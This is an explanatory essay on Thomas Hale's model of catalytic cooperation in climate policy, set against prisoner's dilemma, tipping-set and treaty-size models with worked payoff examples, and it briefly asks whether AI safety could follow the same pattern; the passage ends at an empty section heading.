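# Catalytic cooperation: falling clean-technology costs as an alternative to the climate prisoner's dilemma, and whether AI safety could follow

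## Why climate mitigation is modelled as a prisoner's dilemma

Catalytic cooperation is a model of how countries come to act on a shared problem when early action by a few makes action cheaper or more attractive for the rest. The political scientist Thomas Hale proposed it for climate mitigation, the effort to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, in *Catalytic cooperation* (2018), citing the falling cost of solar and wind power as part of his evidence. He meant it to correct the usual model, the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Early work on AI safety might similarly make caution cheaper for later developers.

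### The atmosphere as a commons

A commons is a resource that economists call non-excludable, because nobody can be kept from using it, and rival, because each use leaves less for others. The atmosphere has both properties. No country can keep another's carbon dioxide out of the air, and emissions from any country affect the climate worldwide. Each tonne also uses up part of the limited amount that the world can emit before warming passes a given level. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before it is 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. It projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, and at that rate the remainder would last less than four years.

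The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the standard account of such resources in 1968, calling the problem "the tragedy of the commons". Each user keeps the whole gain from using the resource a little more but bears only a fraction of the damage, so everyone overuses it and ends up worse off. Cutting emissions poses the same problem in reverse. A country that pays for a cut receives only its own share of the avoided damage, and the rest of the benefit goes to other countries, which may have paid nothing. Benefiting from others' efforts without contributing is called free-riding.

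### Two countries

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested suspects. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept silent. In the climate version, suppose that abatement (cutting emissions) costs a country 5 and prevents damage worth 3 to each of the two countries. The table lists country A's result first and country B's second.

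| | B abates | B does not abate |
|---|---|---|
| A abates | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| A does not abate | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both abate, each pays 5 and receives 3 from its own effort and 3 from the other's, for a net gain of 1. If only A abates, it pays 5 and receives 3, for a net loss of 2, while B receives 3 and pays nothing.

If B abates, A gets 1 by abating and 3 by not abating. If B does not abate, A loses 2 by abating and gets 0 by not abating. Not abating is better for A by 2 in both cases, so A does not have to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so neither country abates and each gets 0, when each could have had 1 if both had abated.

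The difference of 2 is the cost of abating, 5, minus the 3 that a country gains from its own abatement. The dilemma therefore exists only when abatement costs between 3 and 6. In that range the two countries gain if both abate, but each does better by not abating. If abatement cost less than 3, each country would do it out of self-interest, and if it cost more than 6, the two countries together would lose by it.

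Promises alone do not solve the problem. If A believes B's promise to abate, A gets 3 by breaking its own promise and 1 by keeping it. A penalty of more than 2 for not abating, or a payment of more than 2 for abating, would change A's mind. A would also abate if it could rely on B to abate when, and only when, A did, because A would then be choosing between 1 for abating and 0 for not abating. Theorists of cooperation have therefore spent much of their effort on treaties, monitoring and sanctions, which are ways of making promises credible.

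### Many countries

With more than two players, a player's payoff depends on how many of the others cooperate, which the two-player table cannot show. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used a diagram instead. He assumed that all players are identical and that only the number who cooperate matters. The horizontal axis shows how many of the others cooperate, and the vertical axis shows the payoff to one player. One curve shows that player's payoff from not cooperating, and a second curve, which is always lower, shows the payoff from cooperating. Both rise to the right because everyone gains when more of the others cooperate. The helmets in the title are those of ice-hockey players. Schelling quotes one who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did, and who said that all of them would wear one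 if the league required it.

In an example with ten identical countries, a country that abates still bears a cost of 5, but its abatement now brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. Each country's abatement is therefore worth 10 to the world and 1 to itself.

| Other countries that abate | Payoff from not abating | Payoff from abating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 |

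The right-hand column is lower than the middle one in every row, so each country does better by not abating. Yet each country gets 5 if all ten abate and 0 if none does.

Hale calls the vertical distance between the two curves the inducement cost, which is the payment or penalty needed to make an unwilling country cooperate. It is 4 in this example and was 2 in the two-country game. Governments can try to cover it with side-payments, sanctions, or by tying climate policy to another matter such as trade, an approach that proponents of treaties and "climate clubs" have worked out in detail.

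Schelling also defines k, the size of the smallest group whose members would gain by cooperating if everyone else did nothing. With ten countries, k is 6, because five countries abating together only break even, while six get 1 each. (Hale describes k as the point where action and inaction have equal payoffs. Since the two curves never meet, this is right only if "inaction" means that nobody acts.) A group of six is worth forming, but it is unstable without some contract or penalty, because the four countries outside get 6 each and any member that left would get 5 instead of 1. Schelling described such a coalition as profitable for its members, who resent the free riders, but more profitable for those who stay out.

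A successful group also does not necessarily draw in the rest. In the example, the four outsiders already get 6 each, and they would get only 5 each if all four joined. Once the first six have committed, the others have no reason to abate, even as a bloc, although the world as a whole would gain if they did. Schelling noted that a coalition can in this sense be too large, leaving the outsiders with nothing to gain from forming their own. The six could pay the outsiders or threaten to disband, but the threat works only if the outsiders believe it.

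Real countries are not identical. China produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project, so a handful of large emitters might amount to a k-group where fifty small states would not. Hale allows that, even in the older model, a dominant state or a coalition of great powers may find it worthwhile to provide a public good despite free riders. Whether the large emitters are in that position depends on their actual costs and the damage they expect.

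The shape of the curves matters as well. In the example the gap stays at 4 however many countries abate, but Schelling drew cases in which it widens or narrows. When some whalers limit their catch, they leave more whales for those who do not, and the advantage of staying out grows. When shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, each new contributor makes joining cheaper for the next. Hale's revision amounts to the claim that climate mitigation can resemble the lighthouse more than the whales, because past action lowers the cost of future action. He writes the older model's payoff to country *i* as

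gᵢ(A) = vᵢ[P(A)] − cᵢ(a)

where A is the sum of all countries' contributions, P(A) the amount of mitigation they produce, vᵢ the value that country *i* places on it, and cᵢ(a) the cost of its own contribution *a*. In the example the first term is simply the number of countries that abate, and the second is 5. The older model takes the value and the cost as given, and neither changes with what other countries have done before.

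### From Kyoto to Paris

A national government can fine people who overuse a commons, but states have no such authority above them. Carattini, Levin and Tavoni, in *Cooperation in the Climate Commons*, give the lack of a supranational body to enforce treaties as one reason why international cooperation on climate is so hard.

Governments tried the remedy that the model suggests in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. They negotiated legally binding emission targets for developed countries, with rules for monitoring and enforcement (Patt, Rajamani and colleagues 2022, *International cooperation*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's sixth assessment). But the treaty bound only the states that joined it, and the United States rejected it. By Hale's account, the cuts were also modest, the sanctions were minimal, and industrial growth in emerging economies soon outpaced the cuts. Governments tried to take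 a second step at Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, blamed both disappointments on the structure of the problem, which can produce such results even when leaders are rational. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledge-and-review: each country sets its own target, other countries review it, and every country renews its target every five years. The agreement's obligations are mainly procedural, and the targets are not binding under international law. In Schelling's diagram, such an agreement leaves the gap between the curves about the same, so analysts who see climate as a commons problem have expected little from Paris.

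Agreement on common texts has not become easier since. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026 ended without an overall deal after almost 50 extra hours of talks, chiefly because governments disagreed over whether to reaffirm a transition away from fossil fuels. They adopted decisions on several separate items. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, reported that these did not include guidance on what national pledges should contain.

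### What the model predicts

In its extreme form, the model implies that no country acts without a credible agreement that others will act too, but most people who use it claim less. Patt and colleagues note that the commons view allows for ambitious action by a single country, but implies that countries would do more, and do it faster, under a cooperative agreement. The two versions differ because countries in the worked games can only act or not act, whereas real governments choose among many measures. In the two-country game, a country would gain by taking a measure alone if it cost 2 and brought each country 3. The sensible prediction is therefore that, without enforcement, countries take only the measures that pay for themselves domestically, which is well short of what would be best for all of them together.

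Global emissions are compatible with the prisoner's dilemma but are weak evidence for it. Total carbon dioxide emissions were on course to rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026. According to the UN's latest Emissions Gap Report, as summarised in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), all planned national measures together would cut greenhouse gases by no more than 15% by 2035, against the 45% needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The same shortfall would appear if fossil-fuel interests blocked climate policy at home, whether or not any government considered free riders abroad.

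Kyoto's results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Patt and colleagues credit the protocol with substantial avoided emissions, and count 20 countries with Kyoto targets whose emissions fell in absolute terms for a decade. A defender of the model can answer that it predicts action by countries that have accepted binding targets, though a critic can reply that the penalties were too small to explain why these countries acted.

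A better way to test the model is to look at how countries respond to one another. In Schelling's diagram, a country prefers to stay out whatever others do. The model would be wrong about climate if countries regularly acted at a real loss to themselves with no promise from anyone else, or if action by some regularly led others to join without payment or penalty.

Suppose that the cost of abatement in the two-country game fell from 5 to 2. Abating alone would then gain a country 1 instead of losing it 2, abating together would gain each country 4, and both would abate whatever the other did. The reasoning about prisoner's dilemmas would still be sound, but the countries would no longer be in one. *Transforming Climate Dilemmas from Tragedy to Cooperation (2021)* notes that the prisoner's dilemma is one of many possible models of climate politics, and that a change in how countries rank the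 outcomes turns it into another. One alternative is the Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate provided that the other does. Most of the disagreement over Hale's proposal is about which game countries are in and whether the early movers changed it. Hale starts from the observation that, over some two decades, a number of countries, cities and companies took costly action on climate change with no guarantee that anyone would follow, which is hard to reconcile with the extreme form of the prediction.

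## Hale's model of catalytic cooperation

Hale accounts for these early movers by changing three assumptions of the commons model. He supposes that acting can bring the actor benefits that others don't share, that countries differ widely in how much they gain or lose by acting, and that past action makes further action cheaper or more attractive. Action by a few willing countries can then draw in less willing ones. Where these conditions hold, he argues, the main barrier to cooperation is that too few actors have a reason to begin, rather than free-riding.

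Hale's 2018 working paper attributed the three features to climate mitigation as a whole. The version published in *Global Environmental Politics* in 2020 attributed them only to "important elements" of it. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since what holds for solar power may not hold for cement or forests.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom had already argued that climate change consists of many smaller problems, which cities, farmers and companies can tackle at their own scale. Hale accepts this but thinks it leaves open how to motivate those who do not want to act and how action in one place affects choices elsewhere.

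### The added term

Hale adds one term, bᵢ(a), to the older model's payoff:

gᵢ(A) = vᵢ[P(A)] − cᵢ(a) + bᵢ(a)

As before, vᵢ is the value that actor *i* places on P(A), the mitigation that everyone's contributions, A, produce, and cᵢ(a) is the cost of its own contribution, *a*. The new term is the private benefit that an actor gets only if it contributes. An actor may be a city or a company as well as a country.

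As A grows, the cost *c* falls and *b* and *v* rise. A means past action in these relationships, but in P(A) it includes what actors are doing now. The model therefore describes a series of rounds, although the equation has no symbol for time.

### Private benefits and unequal countries

Many climate measures are joint goods, which yield both a public and a private benefit. Cutting coal use cleans the local air, and other measures reduce traffic, make energy supplies more secure or build a new industry. Hale cites the political scientist Phillip Lipscy's suggestion that policymakers more often than not treat mitigation as a secondary consideration. Hale also counts political and commercial rewards as private benefits. The mayor of a progressive city may win votes with an ambitious target, and a company with a green brand may win customers.

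This definition of private benefit is so broad that every unexplained act of mitigation could be counted as proof of a hidden benefit, in which case nothing could contradict the model. To test it, researchers would have to measure the benefit separately, for example in avoided illness or votes, and then check whether the actors with the most to gain moved first.

The second feature is that actors differ. Sweden and Costa Rica have plentiful hydropower and had already almost decarbonised their electricity. Small island states face threats to their existence, while some cooler inland regions might benefit from warming for a time. Political institutions add to these differences. Rural voters are often overrepresented in legislatures, and in rich countries they tend to oppose climate policy. But governments that depend on rural votes also have a reason to pay farmers for wind and solar power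 through feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers a price. Large cities face less organised opposition than national governments do, because fossil-fuel producers are concentrated in particular regions.

These differences matter because some countries can gain from acting even when the average country would not. Suppose acting costs each country 10. If every country gains 6, none acts. If the average gain is still 6 but a few countries gain 11, those few act.

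### How past action changes later choices

The third feature, increasing returns, means that action by the willing makes later action more attractive to the unwilling. The most familiar example is technology. Firms learn to make and install solar panels and wind turbines more cheaply as they produce more of them, so *c* falls for later buyers. Hale argues that the price falls of recent decades were possible only because first movers such as California, Denmark and Germany had paid for early deployment. Some technologies also become more useful as they spread. As more people buy electric cars, for example, charging stations and mechanics become more common, which raises *b* for later buyers.

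Governments also learn from one another's policies, which makes it easier to avoid mistakes that another government has made and understood. The European Commission struggled to run its emissions trading system, under which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. When China built its own, it drew on foreign expertise and experimented in its provinces first.

Third, norms can raise *v*. When enough respected actors treat a practice as normal, others may adopt it with little further argument. Scholars of international relations call this a norm cascade. Hale's evidence for this is thin. He conceded in 2018 that norms of decarbonisation were not yet widespread, and offered the movement to sell shares in fossil-fuel companies as a partial example.

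Early action also creates new constituencies, because the makers and users of a new technology gain a stake in its growth and lobby for it. At first they are too weak to beat established industries, but they can grow in places where those industries have little power and then compete elsewhere. Similarly, early rounds of tariff cuts helped multinational companies expand, and these companies then pressed their governments for more open trade.

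The assumption that *b* always rises with past action is doubtful. More chargers make an electric car more useful, but latecomers hoping to lead an export industry may find the market taken. Whether private benefits grow or shrink overall as others act may differ from one technology to another.

### When acting pays

Hale states in the working paper that acting is strictly better than not acting whenever vᵢ[P(A)] + bᵢ(a) > cᵢ(a). This condition omits something. A country that does nothing still enjoys whatever mitigation the others produce. If A₋ stands for the contributions of everybody else, the two payoffs are:

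| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Act | vᵢ[P(A₋ + a)] − cᵢ(a) + bᵢ(a) |
| Do not act | vᵢ[P(A₋)] |

Subtracting the second from the first gives the condition for acting:

vᵢ[P(A₋ + a)] − vᵢ[P(A₋)] + bᵢ(a) > cᵢ(a)

The first two terms together are the value the actor gets from its own addition to the public good. That value plus the private benefit has to exceed the cost.

The two conditions differ greatly when many others are already acting. In the commons model, each of ten identical countries can abate at a cost of 5, which brings 1 to every country and has no private benefit. If nine have abated and the tenth joins, total mitigation is worth 10 to it. Because this exceeds the cost of 5, the working paper's condition implies that the tenth should join. But its own abatement adds only 1, so it gets 5 by joining and 9 by staying out. The two conditions agree when nobody else acts, which is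 roughly the case Hale has in mind when he describes actors who care so much that their own contribution could justify its cost.

Most of his argument still holds after the correction. Nobody gets the private benefit without acting, so *b* counts in full, and an actor whose private benefit exceeds its cost will act whatever the others do. A fall in *c* also counts in full. His claims about *v* are too strong. If a government comes to value a stable climate twice as much, it also values other countries' efforts twice as much. Its incentive to act rises only because it values its own contribution more, and a small country's contribution is tiny. Hale is right that a higher *v* reduces the number of actors needed for a group to gain by acting together, but members of such a group may still gain more by leaving it. A norm has more effect if voters or other governments praise and blame a country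 for its own conduct, since such praise is a private benefit.

The correction also helps separate two reasons for doing nothing. A country may value mitigation highly but leave it to others, which is free-riding, or it may not value mitigation much. Hale believes that the second is common. Fishermen who protect a shared stock get fish, but those who protect the climate avoid future damage, which may mean little to a corrupt government with large oil reserves or a company focused on its next quarterly report. A treaty that exchanges their cuts for other countries' cuts offers such actors something they hardly want. Cheaper technology appeals both to free-riders and to those who place little value on mitigation, because it lowers *c*.

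### Ten actors

Suppose ten actors each gain 1 from their own effect on the climate. They also get private benefits, which are 9 for the first actor, 8 for the second and so on down to 0 for the tenth. Acting costs 10 at the start, and the cost falls by 1 each time an actor joins. An actor joins if its total gain at least equals the cost, and nobody leaves.

The first actor gains 1 + 9 = 10 at a cost of 10, so it joins. The cost then falls to 9, which equals the second actor's gain, so the second joins too. The third gains 8 at a cost of 8. The process continues until the tenth actor, which has no private benefit, joins at a cost of 1. If the cost had stayed at 10, only the first actor would have joined.

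The table shows what each actor would pay if all those before it had joined, under three assumptions about cost.

| Actor | Gain from acting | Cost starts at 10, falls by 1 | Cost starts at 10, falls by 0.5 | Cost starts at 10.5, falls by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2nd | 9 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 3rd | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 6th | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 10th | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.6 |

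If each actor that joins lowers the cost by only 0.5, the process stops after the first, because the second would gain 9 at a cost of 9.5. It also stops after the first if the cost falls by 1 but the actor that would gain 9 is missing, because the cost is then 9 and the next actor would gain only 8. In both cases, the first mover has lowered the cost for everyone, but nobody follows. If its effort also gives each of the others a benefit of 1, they receive that benefit without acting, while the first mover only breaks even.

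In the last column, nobody starts unaided. A payment of 0.5 would bring in the first actor, and payments of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would bring in the next four. The remaining five would then join without payment, so subsidies totalling 1.5 would secure action by all ten. Hale allows for this combination of payments and voluntary action. He expects the traditional tools of payments, sanctions and agreements to remain necessary where there are too few willing actors or the returns are too weak.

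In Schelling's diagram, increasing returns bend the curve for cooperating upwards. If they are strong enough, it crosses the curve for not cooperating at a tipping point, which Hale labels T. Beyond T, an actor does better by cooperating whatever others do. Each of the ten actors has its own tipping point, and the chain continues only if earlier joiners lower the cost enough to reach the next one. Even if the curves don't cross, they may move closer together, which makes the remaining actors easier to induce to cooperate. The model does not specify how far the cost falls with each joiner or how evenly the actors are spaced, and Hale says the theory cannot predict how far the process will go.

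### Why more actors can help

Theorists of collective action usually expect cooperation to be harder in larger groups, because each actor's contribution matters less and an agreement takes longer to negotiate. Hale, following the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, argues that large numbers can help when actors differ and when early action lowers the cost for others. A larger group is more likely to contain a few members with an unusually strong reason to act. In a negotiation, equally strong opponents would largely offset their influence, but in a catalytic process opponents cannot stop them from going first.

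A larger group is also less likely to have gaps. In the ten-actor example, the process failed when the second actor was missing, but a city or a company with a private benefit of 8 could have taken its place. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had described the same pattern in riots and strikes. Each person joins once enough others have, so one missing person can stop the spread.

Having more actors does not help by itself, though. If a country is divided into ten cities, each city has a tenth of the country's effect on the climate, so it gains less from its own contribution. The division helps only if some of the cities have private benefits that are high relative to their costs. Hale adds that small actors' incentives also depend on the kind of public good. Each tonne of avoided emissions does some good, so even a small actor benefits a little from its own cuts. If a good appears only after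 contributions pass a threshold, a small actor gets nothing from its own contribution and must rely on private benefits.

### Catalytic institutions and the Paris Agreement

Hale uses the term "catalytic institution" for one that aims to get early action started and increase that action's effect on later action, rather than to make promises credible. He considers the Paris Agreement perhaps the first major international regime with this as its central purpose.

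Flexible pledges help cooperation begin. A binding treaty requires a minimum contribution, so a government willing to do somewhat less may stay out, while an ambitious one has little reason to go beyond the terms that everyone could accept. Under the Paris Agreement, each government can pledge what it is willing to do. Governments renew their pledges every five years, so they can revise them as costs fall. Hale credits the first round with securing commitments from all major emitters, which no earlier agreement had done, though the pledges fell short of the Paris goals.

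He also sees several ways in which the agreement can strengthen the effect of one country's action on another's. Help in running good electricity auctions lowers the cost of every later project, whereas aid for a single wind farm is an ordinary side-payment. Reviews of national plans can spread knowledge of what works. A common goal gives campaigners and sympathetic officials a standard to hold their own governments to. Governments' rejection of a proposal to grade their pledges shows they understood that such comparisons could put pressure on them. The organisers of the Paris summit also recruited more than 10,000 cities, companies and other groups, partly in the hope that these would press national governments to do more.

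Because Paris pledges do not depend on one another, one country's departure should do less damage than it would under a reciprocal bargain. As support, Hale points out that every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment after President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. In a December 2020 article for the politics blog The Monkey Cage, he argued that cooperation had advanced slowly in the Trump years, although emissions had continued to rise. But governments can easily reaffirm a pledge, so the reaffirmations are better evidence that the agreement survived than that it reduced anyone's emissions.

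Later progress is also hard to credit to Paris because cheaper solar panels reach buyers through markets, and Hale acknowledges that much of the process lies outside international institutions. If governments raise their pledges after panels become cheaper, increasing returns may be the cause, but the agreement may only be recording what they would have done anyway. In the Good Authority article, he also listed things that Paris lacks, including ways to coerce laggards and specific arrangements for industries such as steel and shipping. He expected the politics to become more bitter as fossil-fuel industries began to fight for survival.

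### Where the model applies

Hale sets three conditions for catalytic cooperation. First, actors must differ enough that some will act alone. Second, earlier action must change the costs, benefits or preferences of later actors. Third, many different actors must be able to affect the problem.

Hale names three areas that do not fit his model. In nuclear proliferation, he writes, the stakes of free-riding are high, presumably because a state that arms while its rivals abstain gains a military advantage. With refugees, earlier action does not encourage later action, since one country's decision to admit people does not make it cheaper for another to admit more. In trade, only sovereign states can raise or lower tariffs, so cities and companies cannot go first. Trade is still catalytic in one respect, because successive rounds of tariff cuts built new constituencies. Health, water, energy and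 food security seem more promising to him.

A problem can also change type. If nearly every country passes its tipping point, climate policy becomes largely a matter of coordination, in which governments want to act and only have to agree on the details. Hale also describes a harsher outcome, in which most countries act but a few that depend on fossil fuels refuse. Climate would then resemble nuclear proliferation, and the majority might form a club that imposed carbon tariffs on the rest. Early catalytic success could make this coercion practical by bringing in enough countries to apply it. In Hale's third outcome, pledges fail to bring in enough followers, and action remains scattered and inadequate.

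### Tipping sets

Some years earlier, the economists Heal and Kunreuther (2011) asked in *Tipping Climate Negotiations* whether a few countries could bring all the others into a climate treaty. They define a tipping set as the smallest group whose change of strategy would lead everyone else to change too. Such a group can exist when each country that joins the treaty makes joining more attractive, relative to staying out, for the rest.

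In the simplest game, ten agents choose whether to join. An agent that stays out gets a payoff of 0.5, and an agent that joins gets a payoff equal to the number of other agents that have joined. If nobody has joined, the payoff from joining is 0, so everyone stays out. Once one agent joins, each of the others would get at least 1 by joining, so they all join.

In their second game, staying out pays each agent a different amount, from 0.91 for agent 1 and 1.82 for agent 2 up to 9.1 for agent 10. If agent 10 joins, agent 1 joins too, because joining now pays it 1 instead of 0.91. Agent 2 then gets 2 instead of 1.82, and the cascade continues through agent 9. Only agent 10 can start it. The numbers contain a slip, because once all have joined, agent 10 receives 9 and would do better by leaving for 9.1, which would set off a cascade of departures. With 0.89 in place of 0.91 as the multiplier,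 agent 10 would stay, but agent 9 could also start the cascade of joining.

Agent 10 has the most to give up. In Hale's account the most willing go first, but here the whole outcome depends on the most reluctant agent, whom somebody would have to persuade or pay. Heal and Kunreuther show that, under their assumptions, a tipping set consists of the countries whose joining most increases the others' gain from joining. An eager country may have no such influence. By this reasoning, a diplomat with limited resources should court the countries that others will respond to, even if they are hard to win over.

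Heal and Kunreuther's conditions for climate are also stricter than Hale's. They treat a treaty's climate benefits as equally available to members and non-members, so those benefits give no country a reason to join. The cost of joining must therefore fall as membership grows, and staying out must carry a penalty that eventually exceeds that cost. The penalty could be a carbon tariff or exclusion from an influential group. In the corrected version of Hale's condition, a penalty for staying out has the same effect as a private benefit of the same size. Followers therefore need little punishment if their private benefits are large, but Heal and Kunreuther's account suggests that falling costs may not be enough if those benefits are small.

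Their historical cases include one of each sort, leaded petrol and CFCs. The United States was the first to remove lead from petrol, and it paid to find a substitute additive and work out how engines should change. Japanese and European carmakers had to build engines for unleaded fuel to keep selling in the American market, so other countries then had to adapt only their refineries. Italy had less refinery work to do, because its refineries and filling stations had begun supplying unleaded fuel for German tourists' cars years before the country formally switched. The phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, needed more help. DuPont, the largest producer, developed substitutes that made a phase-out profitable for it, but the agreement also covered poor countries' costs.

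Heal and Kunreuther observed in 2011 that the European Union was not a tipping set by itself, because it had adopted climate policies and the rest of the world had not followed. They thought it might form one with China, whose factories were making solar panels much cheaper and whose participation would calm fears that heavy industry would move to China.

Progress is also harder to reverse in Hale's model than in Heal and Kunreuther's games. In those games, payoffs depend on how many agents are currently members, and a single departure can undo everything. In Hale's model, payoffs depend on what actors have already done, and engineers still know how to make cheap solar panels after a government leaves a treaty. Norms and lobbies are less durable than this knowledge. For example, a new industry that loses its subsidies may shrink and lose its political influence.

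### Learning from leaders

Followers may respond to leaders even if costs do not change. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, models two countries that do not know how much economic return a green transition will bring, though each has some private information about it. The first country chooses how much effort to make, and the second sees that choice before making its own. A large effort by the first suggests that its information about the returns is favorable.

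The first country's effort then affects the second in two opposite ways. It encourages free-riding by making the second country's own mitigation less valuable, because Melnick assumes that each further unit of mitigation is worth less than the one before. It also makes the second country more optimistic, which encourages it to act.

A simplified version of his equations shows how the two effects compare. Let the second country's payoff be E√(a₁ + a₂) − 0.25a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the two countries' efforts and E is the return that the second country expects. Its payoff is highest when a₁ + a₂ = 4E². If E is 1 and the first country contributes 1, the second contributes 3. If the first country raises its effort to 2 and E doesn't change, the second cuts its effort to 2, and the total stays at 4. But if the first country's increase also raises E to 1.2, the best total becomes 5.76, and the second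 country contributes 3.76 instead of 3. In this example, E has to rise by more than about 12% for the second country to increase its effort.

Melnick concludes that learning outweighs free-riding when optimism about the returns is large compared with the risk of investing. "Risk" is slightly misleading, because only the average expected return enters a country's payoff, and what works against learning is the diminishing value of further mitigation. In Hale's terms, what the second country learns raises *v*, the value of mitigation whoever provides it, so it affects that country's incentive to act only through the mitigation that country adds itself. That addition is large when there are two countries, but may be very small for one of two hundred. Followers would respond more strongly if they learned about private benefits, such as whether a new industry had created jobs.

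Melnick compared each country's climate laws with those that other countries had passed the year before, using data on 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. He found that countries did more when others had done more, the opposite of what a simple free-riding model predicts. He found the same pattern with two indices of how strict policies are. On one of them, which runs from 0 to 10, a one-point rise in the average of the other countries was associated with a rise of about 0.84 points in a country's own score a year later.

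He presents these results as correlations, and they are weak evidence of influence. In any year, "all other countries" is nearly the same group for every country, so the calculation mainly compares some years with others. A UN summit, severe heatwaves or a fall in the price of solar panels could lead many governments to legislate in the same few years, even if none of them were responding to the others. Melnick allows for a steady trend in each country, and the revised version of August 2025 adds further checks, but a trend does not capture sudden shocks that all countries share.

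He therefore also examined two American elections. If countries free-ride, they should pass more climate laws when the United States seems likely to do less and fewer when it seems likely to do more. After Trump's victory in 2016, Melnick found no clear change. After Biden's in 2020, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of under 12% over the period. Neither result fits the free-riding prediction. But the second estimate uses about four years of data on each side of the election, which include the pandemic and a new round of Paris pledges, so the change is hard to attribute to Biden alone.

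His evidence about beliefs has a different weakness. In 31 European and Latin American countries, governments had stricter policies when more of the public considered climate change a serious problem. This measures concern about the climate, whereas the model is about the economic returns from acting. A more worried country has a higher *v*, and it would also do more under the older model.

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, supports the same conclusion as the election results. It suggests that American climate policy can prompt other countries to pledge emissions cuts, though a pledge doesn't guarantee that a country will make them.

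## The case that free-riding remains the main obstacle

People who think free-riding is the main obstacle can agree with Hale that clean technology becomes cheaper as countries use it. They object that countries that pay to bring the cost down get only part of the benefit, so too few will pay, and that some necessary measures will stay expensive anyway. The economist Scott Barrett has developed this argument in a series of papers on climate treaties, and the economist William Nordhaus has proposed trade penalties as the remedy. The political scientists Bang, Hovi and Skodvin, whom Hale quotes, wrote in 2016 that the Paris Agreement "does little to restructure states' incentives so as to avoid free riding".

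### Waiting for someone else to go first

A fall in cost is itself a public good, because early buyers cannot charge later ones for it, and one country's use of cheap solar panels does not make them more expensive for another to design or build. In the ten-actor example, the first actor lowers the cost by 1 for each of the nine others, but it acts only because its own gain covers the cost of 10. An actor with a gain of 9.5 would do nothing, even though acting could save the others 9 in total.

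The example also left out a reason to delay, because only one actor at each step could at least break even by acting, so it had nobody to wait for. Now add a second actor with a private benefit of 9, which also gains 10 in total by acting. Whichever of the two goes first pays 10 and breaks even, and the other then pays 9 and comes out 1 ahead. Each therefore does better by 1 if the other goes first, and if both wait, the process never starts. The same problem recurs later in the chain. Once both have joined, the cost is 8, low enough for two of the remaining actors to join, and each would save 1 by going after the other. Hale argued that having more actors makes a chain less likely to break, but it also gives each actor more others to wait for.

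How serious this is depends on how far ahead the actors look. Suppose each actor's effort also brings a benefit of 1 to every other actor, and a leader expects the other ten to follow. Leading is then worth 10, following is worth 11, and if nobody ever starts, everyone gets 0. An actor with a single chance to lead should wait only if it is more than about 91% sure that another will go first. This is a good defence of Hale's argument, but it assumes the leader can be sure the others will follow. It also assumes that an actor that waits risks losing everything, whereas a government that waits usually risks only a delay.

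Some governments did invest early. According to figures Hale cites, the cost of wind power fell by 85% between 1970 and 2000, while Germany spent $1.9 billion on research and subsidies for it, California $986 million and Denmark $709 million. Together they spent about $3.6 billion over three decades on a technology that the whole world could use. A sceptic can accept that this spending helped and still call it evidence that governments spend too little on such technologies.

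### Why treaties stay small

Barrett's case rests on a standard result about treaties, which Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, derives from a simple model. Country *i* receives

πᵢ = bQ − cqᵢ²/2

where qᵢ is its own abatement, Q is the total for all countries, b is what each unit is worth to each country, and c determines how steeply the cost rises. Take 100 countries and set b and c to 1. A country acting alone abates 1 unit, which makes 100 in total. With full cooperation each would abate 100 units, for a total of 10,000.

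Treaty members choose the abatement that is best for them as a group, so in a four-member treaty each abates 4 units. If one leaves, it abates only 1 unit and the other three abate 3 each. Total abatement falls by 6 units, so the leaver loses 6 in benefits, but its abatement costs fall by 7.5, from 8 to 0.5, and it is better off outside. In a three-member treaty, a country that left would lose 4 and save 4, so it has no reason to leave. The treaty therefore stops at three members, however many countries there are, and raises total abatement only from 100 to 106.

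Barrett does not take the number three literally. He notes that if countries deal with each other repeatedly, all of them may join the treaty, but each must then promise less for it to hold.

Cheaper technology can make such treaties smaller. In one of Barrett's simulations, 100 countries can each use machines to remove up to 10 units of carbon dioxide from the air. Each unit costs 79.5 to remove, and its removal is worth 1 to every country. A group of 80 therefore gains by running the machines, but a group of 79 does not. The project would end if any of the 80 left, so they all stay, and the treaty removes 800 units. When the cost per unit is only 19.5, 20 countries are enough, the other 80 free-ride, and the treaty removes 200 units. If the cost fell below 1, each country would run its machines without a treaty.

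In this model, a fall in cost from very high to fairly high reduces mitigation, and the benefit comes only when the technology is cheap enough for a country to use alone. The result depends on countries being identical and on 80 governments finding the exact point at which each is indispensable. In Hale's model countries differ, so each fall in cost may lead a few more to participate. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that every fall in cost increases participation.

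### Breakthrough technologies

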